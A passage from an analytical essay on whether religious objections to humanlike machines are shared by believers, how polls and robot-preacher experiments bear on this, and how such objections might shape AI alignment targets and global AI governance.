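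So far there is better evidence that the institute adds to religious concerns than that it replaces them. It published Chaudhary's essay even though he thinks AI's promoters exaggerate what their systems are, and mainly demands that people be able to refuse AI without being disadvantaged. Leo XIV's conduct also supports this. In September 2025 Tegmark and other prominent AI researchers joined a Vatican working group whose appeal asked the Pope to support red lines, including a ban on developing superintelligence. In his October 2026 address, Leo instead called for steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Tegmark still praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" that month, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*.

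A small charity that needs its grant renewed is easier for a funder to redirect than a pope is. Showing that funding changed what the funded groups taught would require comparing their teaching before and after they received the money, and nobody seems to have done this yet.

The demand for red lines may narrow the discussion more than any hint about superintelligence does. Interviewed in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane warns that treating religion as a source of principles to extract favours some traditions and distorts others. He was speaking about AI companies, but his warning applies to safety groups too. Kharif and a bishop who wants to ban autonomous weapons can each state a red line in one sentence. A Korean woman who wonders whether to write to her father's chatbot for another year also has a moral problem,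 but no red line in a declaration could settle it for her.

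## Do people in these societies share the objections?

Jurists, monks and philosophers wrote most of the objections to humanlike machines, and the people they write for may not agree. The Catholic Church forbids contraception, for example, but many Catholics use it. Nearly all opinion polls measure how people feel about AI in general, which doesn't show whether they object to humanlike machines. A typist in Lagos may dread AI because it could take her job, yet not object to a robot with a face. Kharif, who would forbid that robot, could consistently be excited about AI that reads X-rays.

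### Concern and excitement

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 28,333 adults outside the United States and 5,023 Americans. Interviewers spoke to people by telephone in Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, and face to face in India, Indonesia, Turkey and Nigeria.

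| Country | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | None of these answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 |
| Turkey | 26 | 35 | 19 | 20 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 1 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 |

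Americans were more worried than people in any of the six Asian and African countries in the table, but levels of worry in Western and non-Western countries overlapped. Germans were about as relaxed as the Japanese, Indonesians were about as worried as the Dutch (34 percent), and Brazilians (48 percent) were nearly as worried as Americans.

The Indian figure also looks too low, and some of the apparent lack of concern reflects unfamiliarity with AI. A quarter of Indians chose none of the three answers, and fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. Among those who chose one, about 26 percent were mainly concerned. Leaving out people who chose none also raises Turkey's figure to about a third, close to the middle of the 25 countries.

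Pew repeated the survey in 2026 with more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) mainly reports pessimism about jobs and inequality, and growing concern in some places. According to a Russian summary, APN's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026) ("People around the world say what they expect from AI"), more people were excited than concerned in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh. In Bangladesh only 10 percent were mainly excited, so most people there must have been in neither group.

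The general question is a poor measure of specific worries. South Koreans lean towards excitement, yet 76 percent of them expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, which ties them with Australians as the most pessimistic on that point.

A high level of concern is not evidence of religious objections either. The share of Americans who are mainly concerned about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. Almost all of that rise came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular, and Americans' religious beliefs did not change that much in a year.

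### Why the polls disagree

Within a week of Pew's 2026 report, the polling company Gallup published results from 37 countries with nearly the opposite headline. Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup did find high levels of worry in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

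Both polls could be right, because a person can feel hopeful about AI and still say, when asked to compare, that they are more concerned than hopeful. In 25 of Gallup's countries, majorities of adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that a question that makes sense in one country may confuse people in another because awareness of AI varies so much.

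The gap is widest for India. Google says that 69 percent of Indians in its 2025 survey with the polling firm Ipsos were excited about AI, compared with 16 percent in Pew's survey. Pew offered a middle answer, which 39 percent of Indians chose. Google's survey probably also reached more educated city-dwellers than Pew's door-to-door interviewers did.

### Where a machine takes over a job

*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses answers to International Social Survey Programme questions about particular uses of AI, collected from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries between late 2022 and early 2026. On average, about 60 percent worried that machines would take over many human jobs within ten years, 57 percent would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and about half would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them.

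People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most with the car and the surgeon, which fits their reputation. But people in the Philippines were the most concerned on all three questions, with about 82 percent worried about jobs. These differences make "Asian attitudes to robots" a poor category.

Bautista and colleagues also calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in attitudes that lies between countries. It was only 5 to 7 percent, so more than 93 percent of the variation was among people living in the same country. Two people in Japan can easily differ more than the average Japanese person differs from the average American. Some of the variation within countries must be noise, since people answer such questions carelessly, but the result still counts against explaining someone's view of robots by their nationality.

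Nineteen of the survey's 29 countries are European and none has a Muslim majority, so it leaves out most of the people to whom the rule on image-making applies. Answers about robot surgeons also probably reveal little about objections to humanlike machines, because a robot surgeon has no face and people who dislike the idea are presumably afraid of a botched operation.

None of these reports compares believers with non-believers. Poushter and colleagues break concern down by age, gender, education, internet use and awareness of AI, but not by religion. The social survey normally records religion and attendance at services, and its data are open to researchers, who could make the comparison for cars and surgeons fairly easily. But the survey did not ask about a robot's face or a talking Krishna, so researchers could not use it to find out what Muslims or Hindus think of them.

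### What psychologists have compared

Research in cross-cultural psychology addresses the question a little more directly. In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) suggest three reasons why Asians might accept machines more readily than Westerners do: history, religion (including animism), and greater exposure to robots. The review doesn't test these explanations against one another, and they are hard to separate because Japan differs from the United States in all three.

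Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, surveyed Chinese people, European Americans and African Americans about their ideal AI. The Chinese respondents cared less than the European Americans about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it. African Americans resembled both groups in some respects, so preferences also differed within the United States. The Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota writers who proposed kinship with machines did not ask for machines with faces, and people who want a connection with AI may still object to a machine in human form.

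*Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) compared students in Canada of East Asian and European heritage, and then adults in China, Japan and the United States. The East Asian participants tended to be more positive about talking to a chatbot for company. They were also readier to see human qualities in technology, which partly explained the difference. This is decent evidence about humanlike speech, but participants mostly reported how they expected a conversation to feel, and someone may expect to enjoy a chatbot's company while still thinking they ought to talk to family instead.

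All three works concentrate on East Asia and North America. MacDorman's implicit tests are a reason not to rely too heavily on what people say about robots.

### Mindar at Kodaiji

The best experiments on a machine in a sacred role are in Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*. They start from a theory about why people believe preachers. Anyone can claim to believe something, so listeners look for behaviour that the speaker would be unlikely to choose without believing it. A monk who gives up sex and money, for example, shows that he believes in his religion. A robot gives up nothing, so Jackson and colleagues expected people to find it less credible than a human preacher and to feel less committed to the religion it preached.

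Their first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where Mindar, a robot made to look like the deity of mercy, has preached since 2019. Mindar delivers a 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra with sound and lighting effects, turning its head and torso towards different parts of the room. In a neighbouring building, human preachers gave various sermons without effects. For six weeks during the pandemic, research assistants stood at the two exits and surveyed people as they left. The final sample of 398 excluded 24 visitors who had come specially to see the robot.

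Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about eight dollars, and could donate any of it to the temple. Of those who had heard a human, 80 percent gave something, compared with 68 percent of those who had heard Mindar. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many gave the whole amount.

Visitors chose which building to enter, so the two groups differed from the start. Only 39 percent of Mindar's audience believed in God, against 62 percent of the human preachers' audience, and fewer of them had donated earlier in the visit. After adjusting for these differences and for other religious beliefs, Jackson and colleagues found that the odds of donating were 44 percent lower for people who had heard Mindar, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 66 percent. The sermons also differed, so part of the effect may be due to what Mindar said.

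All the visitors rated both human preachers and Mindar on a five-point scale of credibility, with averages of 3.51 for the humans and 3.12 for Mindar. Jackson and colleagues stress the gap, but Mindar still scored slightly above the neutral point of 3. One of the four statements on the scale was that the preacher believes its own sermon. A visitor who thinks robots believe nothing would have to give Mindar a low rating on that statement, even if they had enjoyed the sermon.

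The effect was concentrated among people who respected human preachers. Hearing Mindar cut the odds of donating by more than three quarters among visitors who rated human preachers highly, but made almost no difference among those who rated them relatively poorly. This is the study's closest comparison of devout visitors and sightseers, and it suggests that people who take preaching seriously mind the robot more. Jackson and colleagues used belief in God only to adjust their results, so they don't show whether believers reacted to Mindar differently from non-believers.

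### A Taoist temple and American Christians

The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, fixed the main weakness of the first. Jackson and colleagues randomly assigned each day to a robot or a human preacher, who gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching*. Over two weeks, 239 visitors took part. Those who heard the robot gave about a quarter less of their five-dollar payment to the temple. They were also less willing to hand out flyers and slightly less willing to pass on the sermon's message, though this last result only just reached statistical significance.

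Visitors rated the robot 1.15 points less credible than the human preacher on the five-point scale, and the temple's own credibility fell by 0.80. The temple's lower credibility explained the smaller donations more than the robot's did. Visitors seem to have blamed the temple for choosing a robot to preach.

Jackson and colleagues randomised days rather than individual visitors, and only over about two weeks, so the random assignment is weaker than it sounds. Bad weather on one of the robot's days, for example, could have affected everyone who came that day. The analysis treats visitors as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the results.

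For the third study, 274 American Christians read the same sermon online. Some were told that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. Those who thought a person wrote it expected to feel more committed to their religion after hearing it in church (6.41 against 5.41 on a ten-point scale). Those who thought an AI wrote it rated the author much lower for credibility and for having a mind, and the lower rating for mind seemed to explain the lower credibility. The study involved no robot, so a machine can seem less credible than a human preacher even without a body.

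The result was in the same direction among Buddhists and sightseers in Kyoto, Taoists in Singapore and Christians in America. Yam worked on these experiments and also on the review that suggests Asian religions make people more accepting of machines. The findings are compatible if people welcome a robot as a cleaner or guide but think less of it as a priest. That would support the objection about sacred authority more than the objection about human form.

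People may donate less after hearing a robot preach without objecting to robot preachers, just as they may give less after a dull sermon without wanting the preacher banned. No one at Kodaiji had to say whether it was wrong to let Mindar preach. Jackson and colleagues also had no group that heard a recording of a human preacher, so some of the effect may come from the absence of a living person rather than the use of a robot. The interview study with Bangladeshi Hindus was much smaller, but it recorded people's reasons for objecting.

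### A study that could tell

A better study would show people different versions of the same machine and ask whether each one is wrong. Turkey would be a good place to run it because it has many devout Muslims and many secular people who speak the same language and have seen the same news about AI.

An experiment could randomly assign each participant to one of eight versions of a machine. The machine would have a human face and limbs or be a plain cabinet, talk aloud in the first person or print short answers on a screen, and answer questions about fasting in Ramadan or a museum's opening hours. A mufti would check the religious answers beforehand, and every participant would learn that the machine is accurate, private and harmless, so that fear of errors isn't confused with other objections.

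Researchers would measure religious practice some weeks before the demonstration, so that those questions didn't make participants feel more religious during it. After the demonstration, they would ask whether it was wrong to build the machine, whether it would still be wrong if nobody ever used it, and whether other people should be free to use it. Participants could then choose between asking the machine a real question and waiting in a queue to ask a human official, which would show whether they act on their stated views.

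If ordinary believers share Kharif's objection, they should dislike the face more than secular people do, even on a machine that only gives opening hours. If they share the worry about religious authority, they should object to the machine that advises on fasting even when it is a cabinet with no face. If both groups dislike the face equally, the most likely cause is ordinary unease at things that look almost human, rather than the hadiths. With 2,400 participants, half of them devout, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points between the groups in the effect of the face.

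Researchers can't assign religion at random, and devout Turks probably differ from secular ones in age and schooling too, so a difference in their objections may not be due to religion. Researchers could test the cause by telling a random half of the believers about the Egyptian opinion that permits humanoid robots. If those believers then stopped objecting to the face, they had probably been following what they took to be the law. If they still objected, they may only have been citing the law as a respectable reason for a feeling they already had.

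A ten-minute demonstration is too short to test the Confucian objection that care robots could lead children to stop visiting their parents. Researchers in Korea or China would have to give the robots to half of a group of families and count visits in both halves for a year or two.

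## Should the objections shape what AI systems are trained to value?

Even if the Turkish experiment showed that most devout Muslims there think it wrong to build a robot with a human face, an AI company would still have to decide how to respond. Developers train a model towards an alignment target, meaning the values, rules or preferences they want it to follow. They could train the model to explain the objection, or they could let the objection limit how the model presents itself and which roles it takes. But they can't use training to meet an objection to the machine's existence.

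### What training can and can't do

The least demanding option for a developer is to have its model explain the objections. A user who asks whether Islam permits humanoid robots should learn that Kharif forbids them, that al-Bur'i permits them, and why they disagree about dolls. The company doesn't have to side with either. Models do sometimes misstate religious views. In Public Square Magazine's *The Soul Beyond the Algorithm*, Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum Association describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for various religions' statements on AI. She got 300 words almost immediately, but found some of the statements slightly off and others wrong. When she asked for references, Claude replied that it had relied on its general training. She doesn't say which statements were wrong, so it's hard to judge how serious the errors were. A model that looked up named sources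 and cited them would probably have avoided most of them.

Limiting a model's role requires more of developers, because they have to act on the objection. They could train a chatbot never to claim a soul, speak as Krishna or issue a fatwa. They wouldn't have to share believers' reasons. A company run by atheists could stop its model from claiming a soul because nobody has shown that it has one. Users who want a chatbot to speak as a god or act as a mufti would lose that option.

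Training can't satisfy someone who thinks the machine should not exist, because training only changes what a machine does. A robot trained to explain the hadiths on image-making perfectly would still have a face. Removing the face would satisfy Kharif, but that is a change to the robot's design. A Buddhist who objects to creating a being that can suffer would object even more if engineers trained it not to complain. Training can also make matters worse. A companion chatbot that discusses Friedman's worry about crowding out human relations with tact and good humour is better company, so its users may see even less of other people.

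The only way to meet such an objection is not to build the machine, which leaves nothing to train. Writers on alignment can easily overlook this option because they mostly ask what to put into machines that are already on the way. But the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) leaves it open in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, where he ends by observing that no form of AI is inevitable and that technologists have to choose what to build and why.

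### Gabriel on fair principles

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, also makes a case for considering religious views in alignment, though he doesn't put it that way. He asks which principles for AI free and equal people could agree on, each for their own reasons, which the American philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. He argues that this is the task, rather than finding the true moral theory and programming it into machines. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, and even someone who had found the truth couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. Building AI on a single doctrine would impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.

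Gabriel suggests several ways to look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept. Human rights are a candidate because they have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the rights that nearly everyone accepts, such as protection from violence, don't settle whether a chatbot may preach. Another method is to ask what principles people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably insist on safety and, more tentatively, on opportunities for human control. People could also vote on principles after public discussion, which would show that they had actually endorsed them.

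He doubts that the many published codes of AI ethics amount to a consensus. A review of 84 of them found that companies had written the largest share and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented. He also leaves religious beliefs out of his list of moral views that AI might follow, while admitting that they would be "the first port of call for much of humanity". This omission is odd in an argument about fairness to people who disagree, although his list does include an ethic of mutual recognition that he compares to ubuntu.

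*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel 2025), written with Geoffrey Keeling of Google, criticises two popular targets for AI alignment: following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". Gabriel and Keeling think these targets give too little guidance when a system deals with many parties and do not adequately address the need to justify the system to the people it affects. They conclude that developers should align AI with principles produced by a fair process.

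This helps religious objectors because it counts everyone affected, not only customers. A Sikh who never opens a chatbot still has a stake in whether chatbots fill the internet with invented scripture. But the people running a fair process could listen carefully to Kharif and still decide against her. They would also have to decide who counts as affected, which is difficult when the complaint is that a stranger in another city asked a machine for a ruling.

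### Zhi-Xuan on preferences and roles

In *AI alignment, philosophical pluralism, and the relevance of non-Western philosophy* (2020), Tan Zhi-Xuan argued that alignment researchers draw on a narrow set of ideas common in computer science and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Zhi-Xuan thought this was risky because values are complex and fragile, and described several alignment problems that non-Western philosophy might help with.

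A sceptic could reply that engineers don't need a theory of the good, only a machine that carries out a task in the way people meant it. That seems right for sorting a spreadsheet. But if a son in Seoul tells a care robot to look after his father, working out what he meant takes some knowledge of what Korean sons owe their fathers, and a robot that takes him too literally may help him stay away from his father.

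Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between answers. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) notes that this tends to treat preferences as values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) points out that preferences change, depend on other people, and can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A widower who has talked only to a chatbot for two years may sincerely prefer it to his neighbours. If a company trains its next model on his preference, it treats the result of his isolation as evidence of what is good for him. Hershock has a similar worry about systems that amplify craving.

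Zhi-Xuan and co-authors propose aligning a system with the standards of the role it performs. They argue that developers already do this without describing it that way. When a company pays people to compare two answers, it usually asks which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which they would enjoy more. The standard for a general-purpose chatbot would be that of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what a person values, doesn't pretend a hard choice is easy, and respects the values of third parties.

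This gives a secular reason for some of the limits believers want. A good assistant helps someone think about a decision, whereas a mufti tells the questioner what God's law requires, so a general assistant that issues fatwas is acting outside its role. But a company could sell a chatbot whose stated role is mufti. The proposal would then require it to meet the standards of a good mufti, and the Yaqeen scholars, who want an accountable author behind every ruling, would say it can't. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors leave society to decide the standards for assistants.

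### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to accommodate several conflicting value systems instead of one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, observes that much of this work focuses on including more people's perspectives and shows little concern with safety. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralistic alignment, which differ considerably in how they would handle a question such as whether a Muslim may build a robot with a face.

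A model can present the range of reasonable answers, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism. Such a model would report Kharif's prohibition, Moosa's rule about facial features and the Egyptian permission without choosing among them. This approach is suited to explaining objections fairly, though someone has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include.

A steerable model answers from whichever viewpoint the user selects. A user who follows the Shafi'i school would get the Yemeni scholars' ruling on complete bodies. This is useful to people who already know which authority they accept, but users can also easily keep switching viewpoints until they find one that permits what they want.

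A distributional model matches its answers to those of a population. If 70 percent of Turkish Muslims thought the robot forbidden, the model would answer "forbidden" in about 70 percent of conversations. That might be useful to a researcher simulating an opinion poll, but a man deciding whether to take a job at a robotics company would get an answer that depended on chance.

None of these forms can accommodate someone who thinks no such model should exist, although any model's answers can mention that some people hold this view.

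### A hypothetical vote on religious rulings

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has 100 Muslim users. Sixty want it to give religious rulings on their personal circumstances, and forty think it gravely wrong for a machine to do so. The company has to choose a policy.

It could average everyone's preferences. The usual theoretical support is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and co-authors explain. Suppose that all the people and the AI system choose consistently under uncertainty, in the sense that economists give to "expected utility", and that the people share the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that the system prefers any outcome that everybody prefers. Then the value it places on an outcome must be a weighted sum of the values that the individuals place on it:

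U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal. If each of the sixty gains 1 unit from the rulings and each of the forty loses *k* units, the total is 60 − 40*k*. The company should therefore offer rulings if *k* is below 1.5 and withhold them if it is above. But nobody knows how to measure *k*, and it may be the wrong thing to measure, because the forty are saying that the practice is wrong, not that it makes them worse off.

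Training on human ratings doesn't measure *k* either. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors report that training on ratings pooled from many people works like the Borda count, a voting rule that uses only the order in which people rank the options. With two options, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, so the word "gravely" doesn't change the outcome.

Majority rule is a simple way to make decisions for everyone, and it counts each user's view equally, but it ignores how much is at stake for the minority. A vote among users is also biased, because people who think a product is gravely wrong tend to stop using it. A company that polls its remaining users a year later might find 80 percent in favour because objectors have left, even if nobody has changed their mind.

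An obvious compromise is to let users choose, so that the sixty switch rulings on and the forty leave them off. This works for anyone who only wants to avoid consulting a machine themselves, but not for someone who thinks nobody should consult one. Whether the compromise has to satisfy that second kind of objector is the hardest question in the case. Gabriel warns that if designers automatically count people's preferences about how others behave, they may restrict other people's freedom, as has happened with sexuality. So the forty need to show more than disapproval. They could do so if people copied the chatbot's rulings into family group chats without saying where they came from, because the forty would then encounter forged authority whatever setting they had chosen.

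A veto would let the forty block the rulings for everyone. This would treat their complaint as serious, but it would leave a convert with no scholar nearby without an answer. Vetoes are also hard to limit, and a chatbot that respected all of them could discuss few subjects. If forty people can veto rulings, it isn't clear why four can't, or why other believers can't veto answers about evolution or contraception.

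*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* offers a way to narrow the veto. It adopts the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, not the number of people who make them. The claim that no machine should pass itself off as one's clergy is fairly strong because impersonation deceives people, while the claim that strangers should not look up religious advice is much weaker.

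The best policy is probably a narrow veto plus user choice. The chatbot would never pose as a mufti or issue a ruling in its own name. It would report what named jurists have ruled and where they disagree, and users who wanted more could turn on a service that a named religious body took responsibility for. Someone behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, who might turn out to be either the isolated convert or a worried mufti, could probably accept this. Some of the sixty would find it slow, and the strictest of the forty would still object to a machine wording the answers.

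### What companies have asked believers

AI companies have begun to consult religious people about how their models should behave. Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah said of such matters at the Vatican in May 2026, "These are not questions a lab can answer." Anthropic said in a blog post in May that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to Fauria's October 2026 report for the Associated Press. The company did not list the traditions but said it hoped to include more. Meta, Google and Amazon have also sent representatives to the Vatican.

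Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at the University of Notre Dame, attended one of Anthropic's meetings with Christians of several denominations. Staff explained the models in lay terms, and the visitors then responded on questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Sullivan found the discussion more rigorous than those she had had with other companies, and called it "nerdy" in a good way. Her account is decent evidence that the company listened, but not that it changed anything as a result, and Fauria's report doesn't mention any change to a model resulting from the meetings.

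Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a different aim in 2025, saying that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". The "or whatever" suggests that he wasn't proposing a formula. Averaging makes some sense for matters of degree, such as how bluntly to discuss a person's drinking, but much less for the views of Kharif and al-Bur'i, because a compromise such as a robot with half a face would satisfy neither of them.

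Anthropic says it doesn't want to align its models with any one tradition, and that it seeks "careful, accumulated thinking on how good character actually forms". Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, worries about accumulating ideas this way. He told Fauria that living traditions absorb ideas from one another organically, whereas AI tends to throw everything together and so makes sense of none of it.

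The anthropologist Webb Keane makes the more basic criticism that the conventional picture of religion as a "rule book" comes from religions of scripture, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Believers live their religion in messier and more practical ways, and followers of some faiths don't regard them mainly as systems of ethics. The religious studies scholar Tomoko Masuzawa adds that Buddhists and Hindus did not think of their traditions as clearly bounded religions before European scholars arrived. A company that invites one representative of each "world religion" is therefore relying on categories that Western academics created fairly recently.

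Keane's criticism fits some objections better than others. Kharif states a rule that a developer could copy down without distorting it much, but nobody could do that with *jeong*, or with the difference between the two sons in the *Mencius* who served their fathers the same meat and wine. Even clear rules need interpreting, as Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*. He cites findings that in a substantial share of the examples people label for training, the stated principles either conflict or don't favour any answer. If a company tells its model not to give religious rulings, the model still has to respond to a diabetic who asks whether the insulin she took at noon broke her Ramadan fast. Repeating a settled opinion about injections may be acceptable, while judging her particular case may not. Razeghi adds that many such choices show up only in the answers a model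 gives once people are using it, so auditors who test it on a different set of answers can miss them.

Keane's charge only partly applies to Anthropic's interest in character, which a Confucian might well approve of. But these consultations are also limited because asking a monk how a chatbot should behave assumes that there will be one, so his reasons for not building it don't answer the question.

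In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three current alignment methods: crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and "constitutional AI", in which developers train a model to follow written principles. They argue that where reasonable people disagree morally, none of these methods gives enough reason to think the model's answer is correct, or enough political legitimacy to impose it. This argument counts against a model that declares whether robot priests are wrong, but much less against one that explains who thinks they are.

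### Training a model on dharma

In *ArGen*, the engineer Madan (2025) tried to train a model on principles from a non-Western tradition. He turned Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, into a medical information assistant. Citing texts such as the Bhagavad Gita, he based its training on *ahimsa*, which he interpreted as safety, and *dharma*, as keeping to one's proper duty. He added helpfulness as a third principle.

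The training used about 6,000 medical questions that Google's Gemini had invented. The small model wrote six answers to each question, and Gemini scored every answer on the three principles. Madan combined the scores into one reward:

reward = scope factor × (weighted sum of the three scores) + severity penalty

The scope factor is 1 if an answer stays within medicine and can fall to 0 if it strays badly. The severity penalty subtracts up to another point for a serious breach. If a user asks about a persistent cough and a phone plan, an answer that recommends a plan can lose all the points for its advice about the cough. A learning algorithm then compares the six answers and makes the better ones more likely in future.

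Madan tested the result on 100 difficult medical scenarios, with a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge.

| Score (0 to 1) | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dharma (staying in scope) | 0.564 | 0.964 | +70.9% |
| Ahimsa (safety) | 0.772 | 0.812 | +5.2% |
| Helpfulness | 0.595 | 0.551 | −7.4% |
| Combined | 0.636 | 0.795 | +25.0% |

The share of answers that broke the scope rule fell from 34 to 4 percent. Gemini, judging the same models, found that helpfulness had risen slightly instead of falling. The table shows the best of 15 saved versions, which makes the method look only slightly better than it is, because a more typical version had a combined score of 0.78.

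Madan gives inconsistent weights for the combined figure. In one place safety counts for 40 percent of the total and scope for 30, and in another place the reverse. The combined scores in the table fit only the version that gives scope 40 percent. With safety at 40 percent, the improvement would be about 19 percent.

A larger problem is that "dharma" here means staying on medical topics, which a hospital's lawyers would have asked for without reference to the Gita. In the Gita, Arjuna's dharma is to fight a war against his own relatives, and persuading him takes eighteen chapters. Madan calls his translation of the concepts reductive, says he has no academic training in religion or philosophy, and does not claim to represent any community. He thinks a real product should take its principles from a formal consultation. He also concedes that the model may have learned to react to keywords without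 understanding duty or safety, and that he tested only single exchanges. Models that act as judges may also mark down phrases such as "I am not a doctor", which his safety principle was supposed to encourage.

The experiment does show that a developer can train even a very small model to keep to a role. If Madan had used fatwas instead of phone plans, the same method could presumably have taught a chatbot to leave rulings to muftis, which would be more useful to religious objectors than Sanskrit names for safety and scope.

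### Spokesmen, dissenters and equal rights

Critics of including religious objections can ask who speaks for a tradition. Public Square Magazine notes that Sikhs have no official living leader who could give a definitive statement on AI. A company that consults only those who reply to it will get whichever view is best organised. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) contrasts letting the people affected decide what AI should value with deferring to experts in ethics. Religions make this choice harder because believers disagree about who the experts are. A Twelver Shia who follows a *marja* has already chosen an expert, but many other believers have not.

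The problem of who speaks for a religion is smaller if the model only has to explain objections, because it can attribute each view to the person who holds it. The problem is more serious when a company decides which roles the model may take, because the company has to choose a policy. But it can justify a rule against posing as clergy without deciding what Sikhs or Muslims believe, since users of any faith or none have an interest in knowing who is advising them.

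Dissenters within a tradition have more to fear. If a chatbot learns that a user is Muslim and applies the strictest ruling by default, it adopts Kharif's position over al-Bur'i's without telling the user that the two disagree. Developers of steerable models can easily make this mistake by treating a religious label as a set of beliefs. The remedy is to let users state which authorities they follow, if any, and never to guess from a name or a place. Even a survey of believers may not show what they would want if they had a real choice, because some will have learned to expect little from their own community. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation.

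Some religious limits also conflict with equal rights. The Bangladeshi man used AI to get around a caste ban on touching certain scriptures, and a priest might object to this on religious grounds as sincere as Kharif's. A developer who accepted every sincere objection would have to train the chatbot to ask about the man's caste before showing him a verse.

Limits on what a machine may be differ from limits on whom it may serve. If a chatbot refuses to act as a priest, it refuses everyone equally, and no human being loses a right because a machine can't be ordained. But withholding scripture from people of certain castes, or religious instruction from women, treats some users as inferior, and developers should refuse to build that into a chatbot, however old the custom is. Some conflicts remain, because religious freedom also belongs to the sixty users who want rulings, and a limit that applies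 equally to everyone can still be hardest on people with no temple or scholar nearby.

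## Should the objections affect the legitimacy of global AI governance?

A company that stops its chatbot from posing as a mufti decides only about its own product. A government or an international body that imposes the same rule decides for everyone, including people who think the objection is nonsense, so it needs legitimacy. Legitimacy can mean that an institution has the right to make rules, or that people believe it has that right. An institution can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. For example, a popular government may have no right to ban a minority's worship, and many people may reject the authority of a fair court.

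Nobody knows whether Muslims would distrust a global AI body that ignored Kharif, because nobody has counted how many agree with her. A diplomat who predicts mass resentment is guessing. But the number who agree with her doesn't determine whether ignoring her would be wrong. A body that claims to govern on everyone's behalf owes an answer even to a small group whose reasons it overrides, though it doesn't owe that group a veto.

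### Three tests for one ban

Suppose an international body proposed that no country should give AI systems legal personality, meaning the capacity to own property, make contracts and go to court in their own name. Pope Leo would probably support this, and the Fiqh Academy left the question open in Resolution 258. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, already opposes legal personality for AI systems in its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (UNESCO, 2021), as did a draft quoted in the forum post *Legal personality & AI systems*.

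John Rawls held that laws on fundamental matters need public reasons, meaning reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion. The ban has such a reason, because a Hindu, a Muslim and an atheist could all accept that people harmed by a machine need somebody to answer for it. A legislator could not justify the ban only by saying that God honoured the children of Adam, because that persuades only people who accept the Qur'an. Rawls let believers argue from scripture if they also gave public reasons in due course.

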